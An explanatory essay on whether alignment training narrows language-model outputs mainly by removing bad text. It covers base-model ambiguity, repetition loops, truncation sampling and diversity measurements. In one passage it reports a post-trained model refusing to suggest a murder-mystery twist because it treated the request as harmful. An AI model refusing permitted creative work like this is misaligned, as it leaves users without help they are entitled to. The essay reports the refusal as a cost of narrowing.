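# Narrower outputs as quality control: does alignment training remove mainly bad text?

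## The quality-control argument and its premises

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train it in two phases. First they train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. Then, in *post-training*, they train it further to respond to requests, which produces an assistant, or *post-trained model*, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many papers use the terms "alignment" and "aligned model" instead.

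Both sides of the debate accept that post-trained models generally give less varied answers than the base models they come from, but they disagree over whether the lost variety was worth having. One camp holds that most of it was incoherent, toxic or off-task, so losing it is quality control. The other replies that good and unusual answers may have been lost too, and that a request for a poem or a list of ideas has no single best answer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, state the two positions as "diversity collapse is harmful" and "it is just quality control".

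### How a language model produces a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ it reads:

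$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible response. There are far too many possible responses to list, so researchers draw a handful for the same prompt (Karouzos and colleagues draw 16) and study those.

Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution at the moment of drawing, through a setting called *temperature*. The model produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

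$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, a temperature near 0 picks the top token almost every time, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens even less likely, whether they are good or bad, because the formula has no term for quality.

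### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, receives the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

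Three kinds of training produce that change. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but only on requests paired with good answers. *Preference optimisation* uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. They usually add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the score as the model moves away from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but fits the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. In the newest kind, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from checking, for example, whether a sum is correct or a program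 passes its tests.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully public case, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. For the smaller of the two "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, Karouzos and colleagues report that these stages used roughly 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, respectively. The institute also released "RL-Zero" versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Because it published the model from each stage, anyone can compare samples from before and after a stage to see where variety is lost.

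### What "narrower" means

*Diversity* here means how much the responses to one prompt differ from each other in wording, meaning or stance. Suppose someone asks a model five times whether cities should ban cars. Five differently phrased versions of "yes, because of air quality" are diverse in wording but hardly at all in meaning. If another response said "yes" because of road safety, the responses would vary in meaning but still share the same stance.

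Each of these needs its own measure. For wording, Karouzos and colleagues count distinct short sequences of words. For meaning, they use a separate language-processing model to turn each response into a vector, then average the distances between pairs of vectors. They also use a classifier to judge whether two responses contradict each other, but they warn that none of these measures shows which perspectives a model has lost. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) measure stance directly by sorting answers to controversial yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

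The "both" category points to a complication, because a model can lose diversity across responses while gaining breadth within each one. Ten near-copies of a long answer that lays out several views would count as very undiverse, even though each copy covers them all.

### Two tails that are easy to confuse

A "tail" is the thin end of a distribution, and in this debate the word has two meanings. The *low-probability tail* is the set of responses a model rarely gives. The *low-quality tail* is the set of responses that are bad by some stated standard, such as a wrong answer to a sum, gibberish, or an insult.

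The tail of improbable responses and the tail of bad responses overlap, though a response can be in one and not the other. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied this overlap with GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. At any step, tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they are sampled often enough to make the text incoherent.

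For a rare but excellent line, take the opening of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the clocks are striking thirteen. A model that had never met the novel would presumably put nearly all its probability on the ordinary hours, with "thirteen" far out in the low-probability tail. It is also the word that makes the sentence. (Real models have met the novel, so this works as an illustration and not as a test.)

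The opposite case, text that is probable but useless, is easy to find in practice. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu. Random characters have a log-probability of −229, a sensible continuation about leaving a message has −86, and one that drifts into copying the complaint has −23. The copying continuation is therefore about $10^{27}$ times as probable as the sensible one. Such highly probable texts are few, and in the paper's experiments they made up less than 0.5% of the total probability. Plain sampling therefore rarely produces them, but a search for the most probable text does.

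Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose as a general explanation that good text carries about as much information as human language does on average, and that text far more or less predictable than that reads badly. If that is right, removing improbable text improves a model's output only up to a point, and removing *bad* text requires some way to judge quality beyond probability alone.

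### The argument

The case for narrowing as quality control comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

- **Premise 1.** Much of a base model's spread consists of bad outputs.
- **Premise 2.** Removing bad outputs is what an assistant is for.
- **Premise 3.** Post-training narrows the output distribution mainly by removing them.
- **Premise 4.** Where a request has a best response, concentrating on that response loses nothing of value.
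- **Conclusion.** The reduced diversity of post-trained models is largely a merit.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about base models, and the Llama continuation above illustrates it. Premise 2 is about the purpose of post-training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) grant it in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, though they write as critics. They say narrowing is the intended effect of post-training, which exists to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. Lake and colleagues note that developers aim at helpfulness, factuality and safety, and typically not at diversity. Arithmetic is the natural example for premise 4. Lake and colleagues point out that someone with a maths problem wants the one correct answer and has no use for a variety of wrong ones.

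The argument depends most on premise 3, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose that for some prompt a base model gives bad outputs half the time, and three good answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Perfect quality control would remove the bad outputs and scale up the rest to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so A would still be twice as likely as B. Now suppose that post-training yields 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 instead. This also removes the bad outputs, and average quality is the same if the three answers are equally good, but B and C have nearly vanished. Establishing premise 3 therefore requires comparing the good outputs with each other, because quality rises and diversity falls in both cases.

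Premises 3 and 4 also support each other, which makes the argument stronger than one in which every premise must hold. If post-training removes little besides bad text, there is little other narrowing to justify. If it also removes some good answers, then by premise 4 the loss is harmless wherever one response was best. A critic therefore needs cases where good answers disappear and their loss does harm.

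Lake and colleagues defend the quality-control view most clearly. They attribute the apparent loss of diversity largely to quality control and to longer responses that each combine the content of several base-model responses. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a choice between a base model with varied but poor outputs and a post-trained one with good but similar outputs. If Lake and colleagues are right, this dilemma mostly disappears, because the base model's variety would consist mostly of poor outputs.

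### The reply

The reply can concede premises 1 and 2. It attacks the other two.

Premise 4 fails, according to the critics, for creative and exploratory requests. It speaks only of requests that have a best response, and a request for a short story or for names for a bakery doesn't have one. Part of the value lies in the set of responses, which no score given to a single response can register. Zhang and colleagues have a neat example in a chatbot that says "I don't know" at every turn. Each remark is perfectly reasonable, and the conversation is hopeless. They accordingly treat the goal as a sum of two terms,

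$$G(p) = Q(p) + \lambda H(p)$$

where $Q$ is the average human rating of responses drawn from the distribution $p$, $H$ is its entropy (a standard measure of spread), and $\lambda$ is how much spread matters for the task at hand. In translation $\lambda$ can be close to zero. In storytelling or open-ended conversation it is not. In these terms premise 4 is the claim that $\lambda$ is zero, and the critics deny that this holds for every request.

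Even where a best response exists, premise 3 may be false, because post-training may concentrate on whichever acceptable answer was already the most probable and drop the others. This can matter even for a maths problem, since there are often several routes to the right result, and a person who draws many attempts and checks each one gains only if the attempts differ. The model may also settle on a wrong answer, in which case concentration makes it repeat the error more consistently. Under premise 4, nothing is lost by concentrating on the *best* response, but the premise does not apply when the model has settled on a different one.

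West and Potts (2025) are the main proponents of the reply. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, they argue that developers should not apply alignment universally, since base models do better on tasks that call for unpredictable output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, adds a reason why people might not notice the loss of variety. Post-training improves the default answer, which is what a casual user sees, whereas the sameness shows only across many outputs.

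### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 depends on what base-model samples contain, so the relevant evidence comes from reading or scoring those samples against a stated standard, and the choice of standard matters. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that a base model's varied answers to a set of factual questions are meaningful, not random text. But a meaningful answer can be false, and false answers to factual questions belong in the low-quality tail.

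The obvious evidence for premise 2 is whether people prefer a post-trained model's response to a base model's when shown both. These comparisons evaluate individual responses, so they can support the claim that people want the bad outputs gone, but they don't measure variety.

Tests of premise 3 have to measure good outputs separately. Karouzos and colleagues do this on six tasks with checkable answers. For both base and post-trained models, they compute the diversity of all 16 responses to a prompt, then the diversity of only the correct ones. If diversity drops from the base to the post-trained model in the full set but not among the correct responses, the drop is quality control. Any drop that remains among the correct responses is *residual narrowing*. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Lake and colleagues compare each post-trained response with five base-model responses. They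 rate how helpful each base-model response is and how much of its content the post-trained response already covers. Helpful responses that aren't covered would count against premise 3.

Premise 4 depends on tasks where the goal is a spread of answers. West and Potts use three such tasks, which are picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against an opponent that exploits any predictable move, and writing poems for human judges. Random numbers are the clearest example, since no single number is best and a model that always gives the same one has failed the task. But they are a poor guide to how much this matters to ordinary users, who can get a random number from any computer. The poems are closer to what people ask assistants for, but the result depends on whether the judges reward originality or pleasantness.

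## One prompt, many kinds of document: why base models spread out

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with something other than an answer. Given only the line "What is the best way to learn to swim as an adult?", it might produce an answer, five more questions from the same list, a forum thread about swimming lessons, the rest of an exam sheet, or an advertisement for a swimming school. All of these follow such lines somewhere on the web, so a model that predicts text well has to give each of them some probability.

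Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background or answer it poorly. One of the Llama 2 samples that Lake and colleagues print is a block of JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Such an output may be a good example of the wrong kind of document, which makes it a difficult case for both sides of the debate.

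### The mixture and its entropy

A *reading* of a prompt is the kind of document that a continuation treats the prompt as part of. If $d$ stands for a reading, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ splits up as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is the share of probability given to each kind of document, and the second is how the model spreads probability among outputs of that kind. The formula holds however the model works internally. If we could sort all possible outputs into kinds, we could find $p(d \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities of the outputs of kind $d$.

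Entropy splits in a similar way. It is convenient to measure it in bits, where a choice among eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$. If the reading is always recognisable from the output, then for a given prompt

$$H(Y) = H(D) + H(Y \mid D)$$

where $H(D)$ is the uncertainty about the reading and $H(Y \mid D)$ is the average variety within a reading. (If some outputs could belong to two readings, as a short reply could come from a forum or an exam key, the sum overstates the total by whatever doubt remains after someone has seen the output.)

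Suppose the swimming question has four readings: an answer with probability 0.4, a list of further questions with 0.3, a forum thread with 0.2 and an advertisement with 0.1. These numbers are invented. Then

$$H(D) = -\sum_d p(d)\log_2 p(d) \approx 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose also that each reading has eight equally likely continuations, which adds 3 bits and brings the total to 4.85. If the answer reading then becomes certain, the entropy falls to 3 bits. The eight answers remain equally likely, and the probability of each rises from 5% to 12.5%. A researcher who compared samples from before and after would report that entropy had fallen by more than a third, although no answer had become rarer.

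The drop in entropy can be larger than $H(D)$, because some readings of a prompt allow more varied text than others. If answers carry 1 bit, question lists 4, and threads and advertisements 6 each, the total is about 5.25 bits. Fixing the answer reading leaves 1 bit, so the answers are again as varied as they were before.

So part of the measured loss of diversity may come from removing ambiguity about the task. Those who see the narrowing as quality control can count the forum thread as bad because it is off-task, which is fair if the standard is whether the text answers the question. But removing it requires only knowing which kind of document someone wants, not judging how good the thread is. Critics also can't count the thread as a lost idea about swimming lessons without checking what it contains.

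### The simulator account

The first full statement of this idea in forum writing was *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay published shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It calls any model trained purely to predict its data a "simulator", and the characters and things that appear in the output "simulacra". The essay compares the trained network to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people with plans but are themselves neither. It compares the prompt to the starting state, which determines who or what appears. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had earlier compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

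In the formula, the prompt sets the weights $p(d \mid x)$. These weights cover good and bad authors as well as genres, since a model trained on human text must predict clumsy writing as accurately as fine writing. In *Janus' Simulators*, a commentary on the essay, Alexander retells the case of a user who asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. In Alexander's view, the new wording changed what kind of text the model was completing.

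That is one anecdote, and it fits other explanations, since longer prompts often help for more ordinary reasons. The account is mainly a way of describing predictive models, but it suggests an experiment. If the prompt selects the reading, suitable surrounding text should make a base model behave like an assistant without further training.

### Fixing the reading with context alone

Lin and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023, on models that are now old. They used *few-shot prompting*, which means putting a few worked examples before the real question. Their 1,011-token prompt described a helpful assistant and then gave three questions with sample answers. They used the same prompt for all 1,000 test instructions, and OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

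Meta's base model Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 when it received only the instruction in a simple template. It averaged 4.62 with one example and 4.74 with the three examples, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's post-trained version. With the three examples, the smaller Llama 2 7B rose from 2.90 to 4.33, a little below its post-trained version at 4.47. Lin and colleagues still thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might need training.

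In the same experiment, plain question-and-answer examples raised the 7B model's score only from 2.90 to 3.18, although they made it just as clear that an answer comes next. The score rose much more when Lin and colleagues added the description of the assistant and rewrote the example answers in a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited, and a closing summary. An answer can therefore be many kinds of document, and their prompt specified a narrow kind.

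Separating the reading of a prompt from the answer is difficult because the more finely someone defines the readings, the more variety counts as ambiguity about the task. If a reading can be as specific as "a cheerful numbered list with a disclaimer", fixing it rules out the essay, the joke and the one-line reply, and it would be misleading to call that "settled ambiguity". The argument works only for coarse readings, which a user would recognise as different tasks.

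Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their results show how context changes the typical response but not how it changes variety. Lake and colleagues, who also found that prompting recovers much assistant behaviour, gave the same kind of prompt to Llama 2 7B and drew five responses per question. The prompt raised the average overlap in wording between responses from 0.17 to 0.23 on controversial questions, compared with 0.36 for the post-trained model, and from 0.11 to 0.24 on open-ended questions from web forums, compared with 0.34. Context alone thus produced about a third of the post-trained model's increase in the first case and over half in the second. These shares are rough, because the prompted responses were much longer and long texts probably share more words.

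### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing token by token. Their *branching factor* is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and the entropy uses natural logarithms. It is the effective number of options per token. A factor of 2 means that the output is, on average, as unpredictable as a fair coin toss at every token. They estimated it from 50 samples per prompt, for base and post-trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The post-trained models' factor was typically two to five times lower. At the start of a response the gap could reach a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2.

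Settling on one reading of the prompt can't directly explain a fall of that size. Dividing the branching factor by two removes 1 bit per token, and dividing it by five removes 2.3, so a 100-token response loses between 100 and 230 bits. The choice among the four readings of the swimming question accounts for only 1.85 bits over the whole response. The rest of the fall must come from within the readings. Perhaps answers are more predictable per token than threads and advertisements, or perhaps post-training narrows the answers themselves. A change of reading can affect measures of meaning much more. An advertisement is very different in meaning from a swimming lesson, so switching between them can greatly change the average distance between responses while barely changing the number of bits.

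Supervised fine-tuning uses only requests with answers, so by the end of it the model should have more or less settled on reading a prompt as a request to answer. Any large fall in the branching factor after that looks like narrowing among answers. Yang and colleagues measured the training stages of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on story writing. In the 7B version, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and preference optimisation by 20.5%. In the 13B version, preference optimisation had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. In a different public set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with fine-tuning and then only to 2.17 with preference optimisation. Settling on the answer reading could explain most of the narrowing in some training recipes, but hardly in the 13B model.

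Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training steers the model towards opening words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. Lin and colleagues had found something similar when they fed a post-trained model's responses to its base model. At 77.7% of positions, the next token was also the base model's most likely token. The tokens on which the two models differed sharply were often stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", and the differences were largest early in the response.

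To test their suspicion, Yang and colleagues used a method from *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024). A base model writes the response, but whenever the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, a small post-trained model supplies one word before the base model continues. In Fei and colleagues' experiments, the small model supplied about 10% of the tokens. Across eleven benchmarks, the base Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8 by itself and 57.9 with nudges from a 7B chat model, close to the 70B chat model's 56.7.

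Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the base model and took the nudges from the post-trained Llama 3 8B. Most of the nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. That fits the idea that a few opening words select a kind of text. But the method replaces the base model's choice at the points where its options are most open, so the method itself may cause some of the drop. The nudges also carry a chatbot's style, as Lin and colleagues' examples did. And the branching factor doesn't measure meaning or quality, so two near-synonyms count as two options, and so do a good sentence and a bad one.

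A base model also becomes more predictable without nudges. Its own text narrows what comes next, since after three forum posts a fourth is likely. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and post-trained models. It also falls when the prompt is a random string with no sensible interpretation, so commitment to a kind of document can't be the whole explanation. Adding instructions doesn't reliably narrow the output. In a task with banned words, a longer list could raise the branching factor.

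### When someone wanted the other document

The discussion so far assumes that the person writing the prompt wants an answer, which isn't always true. A teacher who types a quiz question may want more questions like it. Someone who types the first line of a story probably wants the second line, not advice about the opening.

A base model gives these people what they need only by luck. The probability it assigns to each kind of document depends on how common that kind is in the training data and has little to do with what users want. With the invented numbers above, the teacher gets her list three times in ten. She can ask a post-trained model for the list, and it will interpret the prompt as she intended.

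Post-trained models can also respond to an ambiguous prompt with a clarifying question. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models fragments such as "Actually," without the usual *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Most of these models had already been post-trained, yet they continued the fragments as fiction, exam questions, program code or passages full of Bible verses. With the template, they often replied by asking what the user had in mind. That seems better than a random document, although it takes an extra turn and assumes that the user knows what they want.

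The defence is weaker when the request is deliberately open-ended. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) kept the post-trained models fixed and changed only the prompt format. Across five models and nine tasks, the full chat template gave lower diversity than the bare instruction in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3 8B's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Some of the extra spread may come from text that isn't a story, since these scores count every output, good or bad. That explanation fits the paper's news example less well. Asked 1,024 times for a random news item, a model covered sport, health, politics and other topics without the template, but produced overwhelmingly science news with it. Sports and science stories are equally valid news items, so the template had narrowed the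 choice within a single reading of the prompt.

Post-training can also make a model settle on the wrong reading of a prompt. Lin and colleagues report that the post-trained Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because it treated the request as harmful. Trying again helps only if the model still gives the intended reading some probability. If that probability is 0.1, the intended reading appears at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, but if it is 0.001, this happens only about 1% of the time. Users can work around this if they can describe the document they want, but not if they would only recognise it when they saw it.

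## What base model samples contain: incoherence, repetition and off-task text

Premise 1 is a claim about how much of a base model's variety is bad. Besides toxic text, three kinds of failure count as bad. *Incoherence* is text that doesn't make sense. One GPT-2 sample that Holtzman and colleagues print includes the invented word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. *Repetition* is text stuck in a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that keeps repeating "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place". *Off-task text* makes sense but doesn't do what the prompt called for. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) gave base models the opening sentence of a story, and one output was the answer key to an English exam.

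Off-task text comes largely from ambiguous prompts, as the swimming question showed. Incoherence often begins with a token that is too improbable, whereas loops consist of tokens that are too probable, so a setting that reduces one problem can make the other worse. Researchers call looping text, and sometimes incoherent text, *degenerate text*.

### How a loop takes hold

A model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own output. In the tests reported in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of repeating it in more than 90% of cases. Software that always picks the most probable token writes sentences that are already probable, so they are good candidates for repetition. Each repeat then makes the next more likely, until the loop sustains itself.

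Lee and colleagues separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At each step inside a loop, the chance of staying is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a + e}$$

where $a$ is the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and $e$ is the total probability of those that leave it, counting only tokens that the software is allowed to pick. If $\rho$ stays constant, the chance of remaining in the loop for another 100 tokens is $\rho^{100}$. That is 0.6% when $\rho$ is 0.95, but 37% when it is 0.99. A fairly small change in the probabilities can turn a brief stutter into a page of the same sentence.

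Researchers tested how easily a repetition loop can be broken where it begins. They had a Llama model continue passages from Wikipedia, and counted an output as looping if one repeated phrase covered a large part of it. When the model always chose the most probable token, 26.6% of outputs looped. When it sampled randomly from the more probable tokens, 5.9% did. The researchers then replaced two tokens at the start of each loop with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. This reduced the rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, respectively.

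In the sampled case, some of that improvement would have come from any second attempt, since most random continuations don't loop. The drop from 26.6% to 10.8% is better evidence, because always taking the top token would have reproduced the same loop without the change. It suggests that many loops depend on a couple of choices, and that good alternatives were available at those points. (Lee and colleagues describe the model only as the "unpruned" Llama, so these may not be rates for a base model.)

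Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the high probability of repetition to the training data. They found a strong correlation between loops in model output and the amount of repetition in that data, and loops became much rarer when they made the model pay less attention to repeated words during training. They argue that several earlier remedies worked because they too penalised repetition in the data. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a text recognition paper that reviews this research, finds no single root cause but agrees that the method of picking tokens is not the only cause.

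Training can reduce loops without making a model narrower. Lee and colleagues worked mainly on models that they had shrunk by removing parts of the network, which makes loops more common. One of their training methods reduced the loop rate of a shrunken Llama 3.1 8B from 7.3% to 1.73%. It also raised the number of tokens that made up the top 90% of probability from 148.6 to 202.1, so the model had more plausible ways to continue.

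### How one improbable token spoils a text

Incoherence builds up differently. Suppose that at every step a model has a 1% chance of picking a token that makes no sense. The chance that a 200-token output contains at least one such token is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error, 87% of 200-token outputs will contain at least one error, even though 99% of all tokens are fine. If the chance is 0.1%, the share of outputs with an error is 18% at 200 tokens and 63% at 1,000.

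These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A single strange word doesn't always ruin an answer, but the model bases what it writes next on text that includes that word. Once a nature article has mentioned an umidauda, the most likely next sentence may well be about umidaudas. A mistake can therefore do more damage than the calculation assumes if it comes early, and less if it comes late.

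A base model can therefore be very good at its training task and still write poor answers. It may be right to give each odd word a tiny probability, but software samples from its predictions hundreds of times in a row, so some odd words can still appear.

### Truncation, and what has held up since 2019

Holtzman and colleagues described both repetition and incoherence in 2019, when they compared ways of picking tokens from GPT-2. One method was *beam search*, which follows several candidate continuations at once to find a highly probable text. It got stuck repeating the same text. Sampling from the full distribution avoided this repetition but produced the text that was hardest to understand.

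Their remedy was *nucleus sampling*, now usually called *top-p*. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples only from those. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three. A newer method, *min-p*, drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a min-p of 0.05 and a top token at 0.50, the cutoff is 0.025, so it keeps all four.

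Both methods are forms of *truncation*, which cuts off the improbable tokens that often begin an incoherent passage and leaves some choice among the rest. The text improves but still contains errors. In Holtzman and colleagues' example of nucleus sampling, GPT-2's output seemed to mix up whales and birds, then continued about birds.

Their main finding has held up well. When Lee and colleagues tested a much later model, always choosing the most likely token still produced loops more than four times as often as top-p sampling. Top-p sampling has also become routine, and Kwon and Zou (2026) describe a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9 as standard settings.

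However, truncation is a poor way to break a loop that has already formed. Once the loop's next token reaches a probability of 0.9, a top-p of 0.9 excludes every other token, so $e$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1. A min-p of 0.05 has the same effect when the token's probability passes about 0.952, because no other token can then reach the cutoff. Sampling without truncation would leave a small chance of escaping the loop at each step.

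A low temperature can similarly make text repetitive. In the earlier example with two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raised a probability of 0.8 to 0.94. If the likelier token continues a loop and the other ends it, the chance that the loop lasts ten more tokens rises from about 11% to more than half. Holtzman and colleagues found that output became repetitive when they sampled from a fixed number of top tokens at a temperature of 0.7.

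### A base model that cannot stop

A recent study by Ono Filho shows how badly a base model's text can deteriorate. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, had to write 4,500 tokens from each of ten one-sentence prompts, at a temperature of 1 with a min-p of 0.05. One prompt was about a baker whose count of the loaves was different every time. The software blocked the end-of-document token, so the text could not finish early.

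The text typically degenerated within a few hundred tokens and did not recover. One output repeated "Highly recommended." for two thousand tokens, and another turned into a table of three-digit numbers. Claude Opus 5, a post-trained model from Anthropic, scored short passages from 0 to 10 for coherence and for surprise (how unexpected a passage was given the text before it). About 67% of the passages were mostly copies of earlier text from the same output.

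Ono Filho then tried several ways to revive the text. One was a *repetition penalty*, which makes a token less likely each time it has appeared in the last 512 tokens. Another was to insert a new opening, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every 150 tokens.

| Condition | Coherence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.52 | 0.45 |
| Repetition penalty | 4.40 | 1.60 |
| Repetition penalty, and the model may end its document and start another | 5.65 | 1.52 |
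| Repetition penalty and a new subject every 150 tokens | 6.12 | 3.02 |

The model stayed the same throughout, because the penalty changed only how the software picked tokens and the inserted openings changed only the text the model was continuing. The model could therefore produce better text than it did under the first condition. New subjects mattered more than breaks alone. Inserting a blank line every 300 tokens made no detectable difference, and repeating the original opening sentence left the text about as dull as with no interruption.

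The text also recovered less than the scores indicate. With a new subject every 150 to 300 tokens, 65–80% of the passages just after an insertion were mostly copies of earlier text, because the four inserted sentences repeated in the same order. When Ono Filho excluded the copies, the interruptions still raised surprise by more than a point. But when Claude judged whole outputs, no condition scored above 2.5 on any measure. In an earlier round of the study, three human readers disagreed with part of the ranking, finding the text with only a repetition penalty more coherent than the interrupted text.

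Ono Filho calls the setup deliberately hard, not a fair baseline. A story that should have ended after 600 tokens has little left to draw on for the next 3,900. The third row of the table suggests that letting documents end improves coherence, though the gain is uncertain with only ten prompts. The type of failure also varied by model. The base model OLMo-2-13B produced rambling website text more than exact loops.

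Post-trained models can have this problem too. Ono Filho ran the post-trained Qwen3-8B on the same prompts without a chat template, and it drifted into exam questions or treated the opening sentence as a riddle. Its surprise score with no intervention was 0.58, close to the 0.43 of its base version, so post-training had not removed the tendency, at least in this artificial setting.

### Loops in 256,000 samples

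Kwon and Zou counted degenerate outputs in a much larger sample. They had sixteen models continue fragments such as "Actually," and drew 16,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens from each. They classed an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters repeated five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. By that standard, 6.8% of the outputs were degenerate, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for the Qwen family.

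The 6.8% rate comes from post-trained models, although the prompts had no chat template. Kwon and Zou's model list describes all sixteen as "instruct", "reasoning" or "hybrid" models, which are kinds of post-trained model. The figure therefore shows how often post-trained models loop outside their usual format, and doesn't measure what post-training removed. Some of the loops also showed the effects of post-training. About 27% of the degenerate outputs from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to".

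The count of "degenerate" outputs is also narrower than it sounds, because it includes only exact repetition and misses nonsense and loops that change a word each time. The long outputs, however, left more room for loops to start. Loops began on average after 2,972 characters in DeepSeek's outputs and 6,314 in Qwen's, or about 750 and 1,600 tokens at roughly four characters per token. A 200-token limit would have hidden many of them. Once a loop had started, it continued until the token limit in over 96% of cases.

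### Ordinary requests

People seldom ask an assistant to continue "Actually," for 4,000 tokens. None of these studies reports how often a base model's answers to everyday requests are incoherent, repetitive or off-task, which would be a more useful figure for premise 1.

*Reliability Under Randomness* offers the closest evidence, a breakdown of errors on tasks that ask for a number. With the top token chosen every time, almost all the failures of OLMoE-7B, a base model, were "extra text", meaning that it wrote something beyond the number. At higher temperatures a few invented calculation steps and refusals appeared, but extra text remained the main problem. The post-trained Qwen2.5-3B kept to the format, and all its failures were wrong numbers. The breakdown gives each type's share of the failures, not how often the models failed. The standard is also strict, because a correct number with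 an explanation would count as a failure, though many people would prefer the explanation in an ordinary conversation.

Larger and longer-trained models also fail differently. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models lists to complete, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". There are only five, so a model that continues the list must repeat items or invent them. When the models always output the most likely token, smaller base models mostly repeated items, while larger ones more often invented them. On lists about people who didn't exist, invented items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training on text had a similar effect.

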